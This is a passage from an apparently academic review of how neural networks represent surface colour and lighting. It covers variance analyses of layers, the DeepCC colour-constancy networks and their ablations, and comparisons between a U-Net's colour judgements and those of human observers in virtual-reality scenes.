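The surface and the light each account for half of the variance in both units. Their sum depends only on the surface, and their difference only on the light. A readout could therefore recover either one perfectly from this layer. (Unit C has to use the surroundings, because its activations for the two matched combinations are 9 and 1.)

A successful readout also does not show that the information controls the network's output. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested this for the direction from which a camera views two objects. Ding rendered scenes in which the objects' centres always fell on the same two pixels, and fitted linear readouts to eight pretrained models. Within the range of camera positions used for fitting, the readouts were no better than a decoder that used only measurements of the objects' outlines and shadows.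 Outside that range, the readouts from seven of the models had errors of 6° to 8°, while the decoder's error rose to 63°. Ding then edited the activations that carried the viewing direction in one of the models, the image generator PixArt-α. Later layers did receive information about direction from these activations, but the edits changed the objects in the generated image and did not turn the viewpoint.

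Readouts of the illuminant need the same kind of check. The average colour of an image is often a fair guide to the colour of the light, so a readout should be more accurate than an estimate based on that average, for lights and surfaces outside the range used for fitting. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues argue that an accurate estimate of the illuminant is not sufficient for human-like colour constancy, so even a very accurate readout would not show that a network has it.

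### How Aubry and Russell divided the variance of whole layers

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, tested three networks: AlexNet, a network of the same structure trained to recognise places, and an early network from the VGG group at Oxford. They rendered 3D models of 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets with matte surfaces. In each experiment they crossed the object's design (which chair or car it was, for example) with one other factor, such as object colour (125 colours on an RGB grid), background colour or lamp position (36 positions).

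They calculated the effects as in the equation above, but for all the units of a layer together. The variance of a layer is the sum of the variances of its units, and a factor's share is its part of that sum. Averaged over the five kinds of object, the last hidden layer had these shares in the experiment on object colour:

| Network | Object colour | Object design | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
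| AlexNet | 24.0% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| VGG | 25.0% | 51.3% | 23.6% |
| Places | 34.9% | 40.3% | 24.8% |

In a separate experiment, background colour accounted for 14.4% of the variance in AlexNet, 14.3% in VGG and 35.1% in the places network. Aubry and Russell suggest that an object's own colour is more useful than the background colour for identifying the object, while both help to identify a scene.

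Flat images gave a different result. For a plain square on a plain background, the colour of the background accounted for more of the variance than the colour of the square in all three networks, with 39.9% against 19.2% in AlexNet. A network's sensitivity to the colour of the surroundings, which it needs for colour constancy, may therefore be quite different for flat patches and rendered objects.

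*Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667*, rather than the paper itself, reports the lighting results in two tables, apparently for cars and chairs. The lamp's position accounted for 0.9% to 1.7% of the variance in the first table and 0.1% to 0.2% in the second. According to the accompanying note, the networks are largely independent of lighting, but the effects of light and design did not separate well. The interaction between the two accounted for much more of the variance than light did, at 21% to 26% in the first table and 6% to 8% in the second.

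That interaction also comes from the light. Aubry and Russell rendered each design from the same view, once per lamp position, so both the light effect and the interaction would have been zero if the lamp had never moved. Moving the lamp therefore produced about a quarter of the variance for what seem to be the cars. The effect differed from car to car, so it mostly averaged out. The light share is small because few activations rise or fall in the same way for all designs, but the lamp's position still matters.

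The shares also depend on how varied the objects are. *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667* reports that object colour accounts for 51.0% of the variance in AlexNet's last hidden layer for cars but only 13.2% for chairs, with the same 125 colours. Chairs differ more from one another, which leaves a smaller share for colour.

The study has two larger gaps as a test of colour constancy. Aubry and Russell moved the lamp but did not change its colour, and they never varied the lighting and the object's colour in combination. Their figures for whole layers are also a poor guide to single units. In a layer of 1,000 units with equal variances, ten units that responded only to the light would give the light a share of only 1% of the layer's variance.

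### Lighting and reflectance in recent models

Recent research on light in large vision models mostly concerns its direction. Chen (2026), in *Where Should the Lamp Go?*, fitted a linear readout to each layer of Qwen3.5-27B, a model that takes both images and text, to estimate the direction of the light on rendered faces. Layers 31 and 32 gave the most accurate estimates. On photographs of real faces, the readouts had horizontal errors of 40° to 67°, worse than the 35° expected from guessing. A readout fitted to rendered images can thus depend on features of the rendering that photographs lack.

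Chen compared five models and found that features from DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, transferred best. Chen left DINOv3 unchanged and trained a small network on its features to estimate the lighting. On faces of new people, the error in the lamp's estimated direction was 8.2° when the training images included composites of real faces and 34.5° when they included only rendered faces. The small network is more flexible than a linear readout, so part of this success may be due to its own calculations rather than to how DINOv3 represents light.

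*PI-Light* (2026) describes the last layer of the earlier DINOv2-base as "largely invariant to lighting", based on a comparison of four images. The cosine similarity of the activations was 0.98 and 0.97 for two pairs that differed only in lighting, and 0.90 for a pair with the same lighting but a degraded scene. Four images are too few for a general claim, and none of the pairs differed only in paint. The activations could also still carry information about the light, because two activation vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 differ by about 24% of their length, which could be enough for a readout to recover the lighting.

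Swapping activations gives more direct evidence about what a model uses. *PractiLight* (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a scene under one light while inserting activations from the same scene under a different light. Self-attention layers, which exchange information between positions in the image, were more closely associated with how light travels through the scene than the other types of layer compared. This fits the need to use the surroundings, but the finding is about types of layer rather than units.

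Other researchers train networks to separate light from the rest of the scene. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, used views from 102,197 steps through a virtual house, each rendered under ten lighting conditions. They assigned one part of the network's final representation to lighting and another to content. In some versions, they also trained a third part on both, for effects such as shadows and reflections that depend on lighting and content together. This third part resembles the interaction in a crossed design. Training with the lighting task improved object recognition in photographs. However, the surfaces in the house kept the same colours throughout, so surface colour and light did not vary independently.

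*Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) found that a network trained to change the lighting of photographs could also produce maps of surface reflectance, although its training included no such maps. On a standard test, its error was 15.81, compared with 17.10 for a network trained on computer graphics with known reflectances. The paper warns that the test's scoring seems to favour odd colours, so the test is a poor measure of how well the network recovers hue.

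Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia (2025), in *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing*, came closer to the full design. They used Mitsuba to render every combination of 30 objects, 365 measured materials and nine lighting conditions, producing 98,550 images. Their network compressed each object's appearance into six numbers, then reconstructed the image from these numbers and a map of the object's shape. The training penalised statistical dependence between the numbers but used no labels. The researchers found that two of the numbers encoded hue, two the illumination, one lightness and one gloss.

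Each of the six numbers is the activation of a unit, so single units can approximately separate surface from light when a training penalty encourages it. The numbers were still partly dependent on each other, scoring 0.67 on a measure that is 0 for fully independent numbers, compared with 1.06 for the standard version of the method. A network trained to name objects has no such penalty, so there is no reason to expect its units to separate surface from light this well.

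### The missing test on single units

No published study appears to have applied the full crossed design, with surface colours and light colours varied independently, to single units in a network trained on photographs. Elumalai and colleagues measured a single unit, but they varied one factor at a time and changed the light only in direction. Aubry and Russell crossed their factors in pairs, but they never paired colour with light, and they reported results for whole layers. Neither study compared a grey surface in yellow light with a yellow surface in neutral light, so their results can't distinguish a unit like A from a unit like B.

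## A network trained to name surface colours under changing light

A researcher can train a network to separate surface from light and then examine it, instead of searching a network trained on photographs for units that do this. In 2022, Flachot and colleagues trained and examined such networks with the Giessen images, which show every Munsell chip under every light. They analysed the networks' outputs and whole layers, but not single units between the input and the output.

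### The task and the networks

The network has to name which of the 1,600 chips covers the floating object. It has one output unit for each chip, and its answer is the chip whose unit has the highest activation. Guessing would be right for one image in 1,600, or 0.0625%.

The network that Flachot and colleagues studied most closely has three convolutional layers, with 16, 32 and 64 filters that are 5, 3 and 3 positions wide. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps only the highest activation in every 2 × 2 block. Two fully connected layers of 250 units follow, and then the output layer. The network has 3.6 million weights. Judging from the layer sizes, about 3.1 million of them connect the last convolutional layer to the first fully connected one.

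The filter sizes also limit how much of the scene each unit can respond to. The images are 128 pixels wide, while the receptive fields in the three convolutional layers are 5, 10 and 20 pixels wide. A convolutional unit can therefore compare the object with the wall only near the object's outline. A single unit can compare the object with a distant wall or patch only from the first fully connected layer onward.

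Flachot and colleagues trained two versions of this design, with ten copies of each. DeepCC learned from images with changing light, and its control, Deep65, learned from images lit only by D65.

### Accuracy under new lights

The validation images showed shapes that the networks had not seen in training, and DeepCC's also had new lights. DeepCC named the correct chip in 76% of its images and Deep65 in 86%. The difference of ten percentage points is a rough measure of how much harder the task becomes when the light changes.

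The separate test set, which showed 330 of the chips under four new lights, was harder. The paper's text gives DeepCC's median accuracy as 80%, but its summary table gives 75% without explaining the difference. Most of DeepCC's mistakes were small, with an error below 5 ΔE for 85% of the images and below 19 ΔE for 99%. For 95% of the chips, it chose the correct chip or an immediate neighbour at least 90% of the time.

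Deep65's median accuracy on the same images was 0%, even when immediate neighbours counted as correct. For most images its error was above 10 ΔE and its CCI was negative, so it did worse than a system that recognised colours perfectly but ignored the light. Deep65 was not trained on tinted rooms, and the unfamiliar surroundings may have caused additional errors.

DeepCC's median CCI for single images was 1, which overstates its constancy. The median was 1 because the network named the exact chip in more than half of the images. In his thesis, Flachot gives a lower average CCI of 0.75 across the colour classes, because the average includes a minority of images with large errors. Up to 13% of the images had a CCI of zero or below.

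### The advantage for daylight colours

DeepCC's constancy depended on the colour of the light. The mean CCI was highest under the yellow light (0.86) and lowest under the red light (0.64). It was higher under the yellow and blue lights, which lie on the daylight locus, than under the green and red lights. All four lights are equally far from grey, so the size of the colour shift does not explain the difference.

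Flachot and colleagues attribute DeepCC's uneven performance across the test lights to the training images, whose natural lights vary mostly along the daylight locus. The yellow and blue test lights fall within the range of these lights. The green light is 4.45 ΔE from the nearest training light, and the red light, under which DeepCC did worst, is 7.9 ΔE away.

The training data could explain this result in two ways. DeepCC may have learned to correct yellow–blue shifts better than red–green ones in general, or it may correct all familiar shifts well and fail only outside its training range. Testing smaller shifts would distinguish between these explanations. If a 3 ΔE shift towards red still caused more errors than an equal shift towards yellow, unfamiliar lights alone would not explain the bias.

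Red and green lights could also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. The four test spectra may distort the chips' cone signals by different amounts, or the chips may be harder to tell apart in some directions of colour space. A control experiment could train a network of the same design on lights that vary equally in all directions. If that network also did better under yellow and blue lights, the range of training lights could not fully explain the difference.

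Flachot and colleagues conclude that a natural range of lights was enough to cause the bias. This is the most plausible explanation, but they did not train a control network on a different range of lights. Four other network designs showed the same bias, so it does not depend on DeepCC's structure. However, all of these networks learned from the same lights, so comparing them cannot establish whether the lights are responsible.

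### Removing the clues to the light

To find out which parts of the scene DeepCC used, Flachot and colleagues tested it on the three altered versions of the test images without retraining it. Removing the six patches from the back wall lowered its median CCI to 0.62. With the wrong patches, which keep their D65 colours, the median was 0.22. With the wrong background, a room under D65, it fell below 0 in all ten copies.

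They ran the same tests on the four other designs. MobileNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-50 are standard networks for object recognition, and ResCC is a small version of ResNet that the group built for comparison. In ResNet designs, each block of layers adds its output to its own input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The table gives median accuracy for the first three kinds of scene and the median CCI for the last:

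| Network | Weights (millions) | Complete scene | No patches | Wrong patches | Wrong background (CCI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.3 | 95% | 95% | 85% | −0.34 |
| VGG-11 | 135.3 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | −0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 100% | 95% | 87.5% | −0.32 |
| ResCC | 0.6 | 85% | 80% | 80% | −0.40 |
| DeepCC | 3.6 | 75% | 40% | 25% | −0.46 |

DeepCC relied on the patches far more than the other networks did. VGG-11 did equally well without them, so the rest of the room evidently contains almost all the information needed. DeepCC's drop in performance therefore reflects how that network learned the task. The other networks used the patches a little, since wrong patches lowered their median accuracy by 5 to 12.5 percentage points, although their median CCI stayed at 1.

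Among the ten copies of DeepCC, removing all the patches lowered accuracy by only 20% in one and by 60% in another. When the researchers masked one patch at a time, accuracy fell by an average of 9.9% for the red patch, 8.9% for yellow, 4% for black and 0.1% for white. Masking the red patch lowered accuracy by 22% in one copy and 2.3% in another. Training the same design on the same images can thus produce networks that use different clues, so a finding about one trained copy may not hold for another.

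The white patch was the least useful, even though it shows the colour of the light most directly, probably because the room's walls are already fairly neutral and the patch adds little to what they show. Flachot and colleagues take the differences between patches as a sign that DeepCC used specific information from them, and did not simply react badly to an unfamiliar picture.

The wrong-background test keeps the object's pixels the same as in the complete scene and changes only the surroundings. This comes close to the matched comparison described in the previous section, applied to the network's answer. DeepCC's answers went from mostly right to almost always wrong, so they must depend on the surroundings. Its median error on these images was 11.4 ΔE, nearly the same as Deep65's 11.3 ΔE. DeepCC appears to have treated the light's tint on the object as part of the object's surface colour.

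All the networks did somewhat worse than a system that recognised colours perfectly but ignored the light, which would have a median error of 9.4 ΔE and a CCI of 0. Flachot and colleagues attribute this to DeepCC's imperfect recognition of chips. Imperfect recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because VGG-11 named nearly every chip correctly in the complete scenes and still had a CCI of −0.28 here. Some of the error probably arises because no chip exactly matches the tinted object under D65, so even the nearest one is slightly off. The pasted object is also physically inconsistent with its room.

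Flachot and colleagues conclude that DeepCC relies solely on the object's surroundings. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, because it makes the surroundings conflict with any clues on the object itself, such as light reflected onto it from the walls. DeepCC might use those clues when nothing contradicts them. The group's 2020 preprint listed a test with no background, which would have addressed this possibility, but the published paper has the wrong-patch test instead.

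### Comparison with simple corrections

Computer vision has much simpler ways to correct for the colour of the light. The grey-world method assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey under neutral light, so it takes the average pixel colour as the colour of the light. The white-patch method uses the brightest pixel instead. Adaptive-surround modulation, a more elaborate method, pools a share of the brightest pixels and gives the most weight to edges and fine detail.

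Flachot and colleagues applied these methods to the complete test scenes. They used each estimate of the light's colour to apply a von Kries correction to the image, then averaged the object's pixels. They measured error as the distance between this average and the colour of the same object in the same place under D65. They also tried the correction with the true colour of the light, which would not be available to a real system.

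| Method | Median error (ΔE) | Median CCI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.4 | 0.00 |
| Grey world | 4.6 | 0.48 |
| Von Kries correction with the true light | 2.9 | 0.65 |
| DeepCC without the patches | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| DeepCC in the complete scene | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Grey world was the best of the methods that had to estimate the light. It suits this room, which has fairly neutral walls and a single lamp. The white-patch method failed on many images because the object is close to the camera, so the brightest pixels are often on the object when its paint is light.

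In more varied scenes, grey world can succeed or fail by accident. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues applied it to an outdoor scene whose grass and trees made the average colour greenish. The method's CCI was about 117% to 123% under green and yellow lights and below 15% under blue and red ones. Its average over all the lights looked reasonably good, although it had not reliably identified any of them.

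In the complete scene, DeepCC does better than the von Kries correction, even though that correction uses the true light. This is possible because no single divisor is right for every surface. In the earlier rendering example, a change of light raised a surface's channel value from 0.5 to 0.8, although the light's channel value stayed at 1. A surface that reflects 0.5 in both of the channel's bands would stay at 0.5. The von Kries correction divides both surfaces' values by 1 and leaves them unchanged, which is right for the second surface but wrong for the first.

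A network can learn a different correction for each chip. DeepCC's training set contained each chip under 251 lights, so DeepCC could learn which combinations of object colour and wall colour correspond to each chip.

Flachot and colleagues also mention light that bounces between surfaces, but this light does not cause the error on its own. With one lamp, the light reaching a pixel at each wavelength is the lamp's power multiplied by a factor that depends only on the paints and the geometry. This factor includes the bounces and is the same in the reference image under D65, so dividing by the lamp's power at every wavelength would be exact. The error comes from correcting with three broad channels, although bounces can enlarge it by changing the spectrum that those channels measure.

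The scoring gives DeepCC an advantage. The simple methods produce a continuous colour, so any inaccuracy counts as an error. DeepCC outputs one of the chips, so its error is exactly 0 when the chip is correct, however rough its internal estimate was. Neighbouring chips are typically 7.3 ΔE apart, so an estimate that is 2.9 ΔE off is usually still closest to the correct chip. If the researchers had rounded the von Kries estimates to the nearest chip, their median error might well have been 0 too.

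Other features of the comparison favour the simple methods. The researchers gave these methods the object's outline and compared each object with itself in the same position, whereas DeepCC had to find the object and allow for its shading. It is therefore not yet clear that DeepCC corrects for the light better than a von Kries correction using the true light. A fairer test would be to correct the images using the true light and give them to Deep65, which chooses among the same chips.

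### How constancy develops through the layers

To see where constancy arises, Flachot and colleagues kept DeepCC's weights fixed and trained a readout on each of its five layers to name the chip from that layer's activations. The readouts' average CCI rose almost linearly from the first layer to the last in all ten copies.

The readouts from early layers did worse even though they had far more weights. The first convolutional layer has about 246,000 activations per image, so its readout has nearly 400 million weights, compared with 400,000 for the readout of a fully connected layer. Later layers evidently encode the information in a form that is easier to extract with a weighted sum.

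Removing the patches barely changed the CCI of the readouts from the first two layers. From the third layer on, removing them significantly lowered the CCI and made it rise more slowly.

Some of the rise in CCI may come from better recognition in general rather than better constancy. This version of the index counts every wrong chip as a failure of constancy, whatever the cause. An early readout might make many errors even under constant light, because the object can appear anywhere in the image and a weighted sum of first-layer activations is poorly suited to finding it. Testing the same readouts under D65 would show how much of the improvement comes from recognition and how much from discounting the light, but Flachot and colleagues do not report such a test.

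The readouts provide even less information about single units. Each readout combines activations from every position in the image, so the first one can use the colours of the object and the wall together, even though no first-layer unit receives input from more than 5 pixels in a row. In the later layers, a readout could also combine mixed units like B and C in the earlier example, so a layer could have a high CCI even if none of its units followed surface colour.

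The output units are an exception because each one mostly follows surface colour, at least in this room. Each unit stands for one chip, and when DeepCC names a chip correctly under several lights, the same unit has the highest activation each time. The training labels required this, so the output units show that a single unit can follow surface colour, but they give no reason to expect such units in a network trained on photographs.

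Flachot and colleagues also recorded hidden-layer activations for 330 chips under the four test lights and D65. One could use these recordings to divide up each hidden unit's variance, as in the crossed design described earlier, but they averaged over the lights for their next analysis.

### The arrangement of colours inside the networks

That analysis asked whether the networks organise colours as people do. The Munsell system places similar colours close together, but the training did not teach the networks these similarities. For each image, the quantity that training reduced was

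loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct chip. For a given p, the loss was the same whether the network preferred a neighbouring chip or one of the opposite colour.

Flachot and colleagues first measured how differently each layer represented every pair of chips. They averaged the activations of all the units in the layer for each chip, which gave one list of numbers per chip, and calculated the distance between chips a and b as

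d(a, b) = 1 − r(a, b)

where r is the correlation between the two lists. If three units have average activations of 1, 2 and 3 for one chip and 2, 4 and 6 for another, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. For a third chip with activations of 3, 2 and 1, the correlation with the first is −1 and the distance is 2. The distances between all pairs form a dissimilarity matrix, which for 330 chips contains 54,285 different pairs.

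Next they used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map. Three points with distances of 1, 1 and 2 between them fit on a line, while three with distances of 3, 4 and 5 need a plane. With many points, the method finds the dimension that accounts for the most variation in the distances, then the next, and so on. In most layers of DeepCC, three dimensions accounted for more than 85% of the variation.

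The last step was a Procrustes analysis, which moves and rotates the three-dimensional map as a whole to bring it as close as possible to the Munsell coordinates. The quality of the fit is

explained variance = 1 − (Σᵢ |mᵢ − fᵢ|²) / (Σᵢ |mᵢ − m̄|²)

where mᵢ is the position of chip i in Munsell space, fᵢ is its position on the fitted map and m̄ is the average of all the Munsell positions. A perfect match scores 100%.

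In DeepCC, the fit rose from 63% in the first convolutional layer to 91% in the first fully connected layer. On the map for that layer, the hues form an almost perfect circle, with more saturated colours further from the centre, and the third dimension corresponds to lightness. The fit then fell in the second fully connected layer, probably because the units there feed into a choice between 1,600 separate answers. In copies with random weights, the fit declined from layer to layer, so the close match in DeepCC came from training.

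Part of the similarity was already in the input, since the chips' cone signals alone fit Munsell space with an explained variance of 66%. Averaging over the lights also removes much of their effect, because the four test lights lie in opposite directions around D65. A layer that followed only image colour might therefore also give a good fit. Analysing Deep65 would show whether changing the light during training contributed to the 91%, but Flachot and colleagues compared DeepCC only with random weights and with other designs.

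The other four designs all had a much poorer fit than DeepCC. Their best fit in any layer was 53%, in the fourth layer of VGG-11, which is lower than the fit of the raw cone signals. Yet all four named the chips more accurately than DeepCC, so Flachot and colleagues conclude that colour constancy does not require colour dimensions like those of human perception.

The logic is sound, because one network with good constancy and a different arrangement of colours is enough to refute the claim that such dimensions are necessary. It is less certain what the other networks lack. The fit uses only the three largest dimensions of each map, which account for just 54% of the variation in the last layer of ResCC, so hue, chroma and lightness could still be present in the remaining dimensions. A readout trained to estimate the three Munsell coordinates would test this. The evidence so far shows that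 constancy does not require these properties to dominate a layer's activations.

High accuracy could make the fit worse. A network that separated the chips perfectly could make its activations equally different for every pair, leaving no information in the dissimilarity matrix about which colours are similar. The fall in fit at DeepCC's second fully connected layer may be a mild form of this. One could separate the effects of accuracy and design by stopping the other networks' training when they reach DeepCC's accuracy and comparing the fits then.

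Flachot and colleagues attribute the difference between ResCC and DeepCC mainly to design, because ResCC had a lower fit even with random weights. ResNet's special structure cannot be the general cause, though, since VGG-11 is an ordinary convolutional network without it. In his thesis, Flachot suggests that human-like colour dimensions require a trade-off between simplicity and performance. However, ResCC has the fewest weights of the five networks, and DeepCC is simpler than ResCC only in having fewer layers and filters.

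### Limits and later work

All of these results come from one bare room with matte surfaces and one lamp at a time. Even the altered test scenes kept the same wall paint, so the networks may have learned the colours of this room under each light instead of a general way to estimate the light. Repainting the walls would be a simple test. Pale yellow walls under neutral light could look much like the usual walls under yellowish light, and a network that relied on the wall colour would label a grey object bluish.

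The training labels are another limitation. Each network learned from hundreds of thousands of objects labelled with their exact surface colour, from a fixed list of 1,600 colours. Ordinary photographs have no such labels. The results therefore show what a network can learn when it is trained directly for colour constancy, but not whether training on object names would produce constancy too.

The networks also process each image on its own, without any equivalent of adaptation, the gradual adjustment of the eye and brain to a lasting change of light. They still achieved high constancy, so a single image of this room contains enough information for this. Flachot and colleagues say it is still unclear how the networks do it. Units that respond to colour contrast are one candidate, but the study did not look for them.

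No independent group appears to have repeated the study, although the images and code are public. The Giessen group extended it in *Object-based color constancy in a deep neural network* (Heidari-Gorji and Gegenfurtner, 2023), which replaced the single chip label with a prediction of surface colour for every pixel. The network is therefore no longer limited to one object per image or to a fixed list of answers. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues later adapted that network to indoor and outdoor virtual-reality scenes and compared it with human observers.

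The 2026 study of lightness by Flachot and colleagues used varied scenes instead of a fixed room. Each of about 121,000 training scenes contained 17 shapes with random sizes, positions and surface patterns, lit from varying directions and at varying intensities. The networks estimated reflectance at every pixel, with a median error of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. High constancy for lightness therefore does not require a familiar room. Whether the same is true for hue remains open, because the networks received greyscale images. Their constancy was also much weaker for a reference patch with a reflectance of 0.6 than for darker patches.

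Ponting, Morimoto and Smithson (2023) trained networks on a related task, to model how well people distinguish object colours under different lighting. They used 160,280 images and trained some networks on the correct answers and others on people's responses. The networks trained on people's responses predicted human discrimination thresholds almost perfectly. Based on an analysis of the image regions the network used, the researchers restricted their simpler statistical models to the lower parts of the objects, which made those models considerably more accurate.

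## How the networks' colour judgements compare with people's

Several of the networks in the previous section named surface colours almost perfectly under changing light, but high constancy alone does not make a network resemble a person. For a closer comparison, researchers have shown people and networks the same scenes, made one clue to the light misleading at a time, and checked whether both lost the same amount of constancy. They have done this for colour in virtual reality and for lightness on a screen. They compared final judgements, meaning a network's output or a score calculated from it, rather than the responses of single units.

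### One task for people and a network

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues based their comparison on the grey lizard task described earlier. People wore a headset and saw a scene drawn by the game engine Unreal. Ten saw an office with a single lamp, and ten others saw a landscape with cliffs, trees, grass and a lake under sun and sky. They adapted for one minute to a neutral, blue, yellow, red or green light before choosing among the five lizards, and made 30 choices for each light. Choosing lizard R meant full constancy, and choosing T meant none. Two other lizards had colours between those of R and T, and the fifth had a colour beyond R, for people who overcorrected.

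The network comes from the 2023 study by Heidari-Gorji and Gegenfurtner, who wanted to avoid the usual approach of estimating the light and then correcting the image. It is a U-Net, in which an encoder condenses the image step by step and a decoder expands the result back to full size. Direct connections between the two halves preserve fine detail. The encoder is a 50-layer ResNet. The network takes an RGB image and outputs each pixel's surface colour in CIELAB.

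For the 2026 study, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and retrained the decoder on the two virtual scenes with all the clues intact. They used five lights, five trials per light and five viewpoints per trial, which makes 125 images per scene. Most pixels in natural images are nearly grey, so a network can achieve a low average error by making every colour duller. To discourage this, the researchers gave errors on colourful pixels more weight. The error at each pixel was

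ΔE₀₀ + 0.5 ω [(Δa∗)² + (Δb∗)²] + 0.2 (ΔL∗)²

ω = 1 + 2 (C / 128)²

where C is the correct chroma and ΔE₀₀ is a later colour-difference formula that follows human judgements more closely than ΔE. A grey pixel has a weight ω of 1, and a pixel with a chroma of 64 has a weight of 1.5. The training therefore included a small element of human colour perception from the start.

The network cannot pick a lizard, so the researchers derived a choice from its output. They averaged the output over each lizard's pixels, projected the result onto the line between T and R, and found the two lizards whose results were closest to the correct grey. The match lies between the true colours of those two, nearer to the one with the smaller distance. Suppose the closest are R, at 1 ΔE from the correct grey, and the lizard two thirds of the way from T to R, at 2 ΔE. The match is then two thirds of the way from the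 second lizard to R, which gives a CCI of 89%.

### Making one clue misleading at a time

The researchers interfered with three clues. To disrupt the local surround, they put the lizards on a pink leaf whose colour in the image stayed the same under every light. To disrupt the brightest patch, they added a bright object that always looked neutral. They shifted the scene's average colour against the light in two ways, by adding floating coloured spheres or by changing the reflectances of the surfaces already there. The table shows the change in CCI from the baseline scene, in percentage points:

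| Clue and method | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors | People, average | Network, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surround | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 | −19 | −17 |
| Brightest patch | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 | −5 | −6 |
| Scene average, added objects | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 | −18 | −51 |
| Scene average, changed reflectances | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 | −74 | −83 |

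The drops in the last row are the largest, but they are weak evidence of how people or the network judge colour. When the colours of surfaces throughout the scene offset the colour of the light, the whole image looks much as it would under neutral light, so almost any method that uses the surroundings to allow for the light should fail. Indoors, the simple grey-world method lost 85 points, and weighted grey edge, which estimates the light from colour differences at edges, lost 67. People lost 76, and weighted grey edge came closer to that than the network did.

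The brightest-patch condition was a weak test because the neutral object filled only a small part of each scene and was missing from many of the images the researchers gave the network.

The network and people differed clearly when objects were added, especially outdoors, where the network's score fell by 64 points and people's by 14. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that the network's outputs for the five lizards were sometimes very close together in this condition, which made the CCI unstable. For example, if the network placed all five about 10 ΔE from the correct grey, a change of 0.2 ΔE could decide which two were closest and move the score from near 0% to near 100%. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain with a more stable score.

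The best evidence of similarity is in the first row, where people lost 19 points on average and the network lost 17. The researchers examined this similarity further in a second experiment.

### Leaves of different colours

In the second experiment, 16 people did the task with khaki, rose, purple and teal leaves under the lizards. The leaves changed colour with the light in the baseline scenes, as real leaves would, but in the altered scenes their colour in the image stayed fixed.

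People's colour constancy fell when the light and the leaf had opposite colours. When the colours were similar, the change was not statistically different from zero. This makes sense if people use the leaf as a clue to the colour of the light, because a leaf that stays purple is more misleading in yellow light than in blue.

The network did not show this pattern. Indoors, it lost 3.1 points when the light and leaf were similar and 3.9 when they were opposite. Outdoors, it lost 24.6 and 27.6 points. The difference is clearest for the purple leaf indoors. The network's values below come from subtracting the scores for each light in the February preprint by Heidari-Gorji and colleagues:

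| Light | Change in people's CCI | Change in the network's CCI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | +4 | −13 |
| Red | +4 | −1 |
| Green | −12 | −6 |
| Yellow | −26 | −8 |

The network lost the most under blue light, one of the two lights under which people lost nothing. (The human averages still appear to count the network as one of the observers, which changes them only slightly.)

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the network's performance depended on the relationship between the colours of the light and the surround. In their conclusion they limit this claim to the outdoor scene, where a difference of three points gives it little support. A fixed leaf lowered constancy in both people and the network, but under different lights. This difference was not visible in the first experiment's averages, which were similar.

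### How strong the agreement is

To summarise the agreement in one number, Heidari-Gorji and colleagues used Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. For the network's scores x and the average human scores y,

CCC = 2 s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

where s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The coefficient is 1 only if the network and people have equal scores in every condition. An ordinary correlation, by contrast, can be 1 even if the network always scores 20 points lower. The researchers then divided the coefficient by the typical agreement between one person and the rest of the group.

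| Version | Agreement among people | Network, relative to people | Best classical methods, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, February 2026 | 0.931 | 0.76 | about 0.57 |
| Published paper, May 2026 | 0.632 | 1.1 | about 0.82 |

Multiplying the first two numbers in each row gives a coefficient of about 0.7 for the network in both versions. The network's agreement with people therefore hardly changed, while the estimate of how well people agree with each other fell by about a third. The average of a group's choices varies less than any one member's choices, so a system without random variation can be closer to that average than most individuals are. A ratio above 1 therefore does not mean that the network is indistinguishable from a person.

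The correlation with people over all conditions is only 0.55. A concordance coefficient cannot exceed the correlation for the same data, so the concordance of 0.7 and the correlation of 0.55 must come from different sets of scores. The correlation was probably calculated with each light treated separately. The eight pairs of drops in the table for the first experiment have a correlation of about 0.84, which falls to about 0.34 without the two pairs for changed reflectances. Much of the similarity between the averages therefore comes from a condition in which almost any method would fail.

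The size of the errors is another reason for caution. The researchers divided the network's typical error by the standard deviation of the human scores and got 0.89 indoors, 0.91 outdoors and 1.14 overall. Predicting the human average for every condition would score 1, so the network was only slightly better than a constant guess in each scene, and worse overall. Simply pooling the scenes could not give an overall value above both separate ones, so the researchers must have combined the scenes in some other way, which makes both the overall error and the overall correlation of 0.55 hard to interpret.

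The preprint's statistics on people also include the network as an additional observer. Including it matters most where the network and people differed. For added objects outdoors, the estimated drop was 16.1 points with the network included and 10.7 points in the published analysis of people alone.

Other results favour the network. Its scores correlated with those of individual participants at 0.75 indoors and 0.51 outdoors, about as well as most participants' scores correlated with each other. Outdoors, its correlation with the average human scores was 0.68, compared with 0.49 for weighted grey edge, the best of the other methods. Indoors, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.79 for the network and 0.77 for weighted grey edge, and weighted grey edge had the smaller error.

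These comparisons favour the network in one respect, because its decoder, unlike the classical methods, was trained on the correct surface colours of these two scenes under these five lights. The network's high constancy in the baseline scenes therefore comes from this training, although the altered scenes were new to it. Testing the network in a third scene without retraining would show how far its similarity to people extends. The task also used only a grey target, so it is unknown whether people and the network make similar errors with strongly coloured surfaces.

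### Matching lightness without the usual clues

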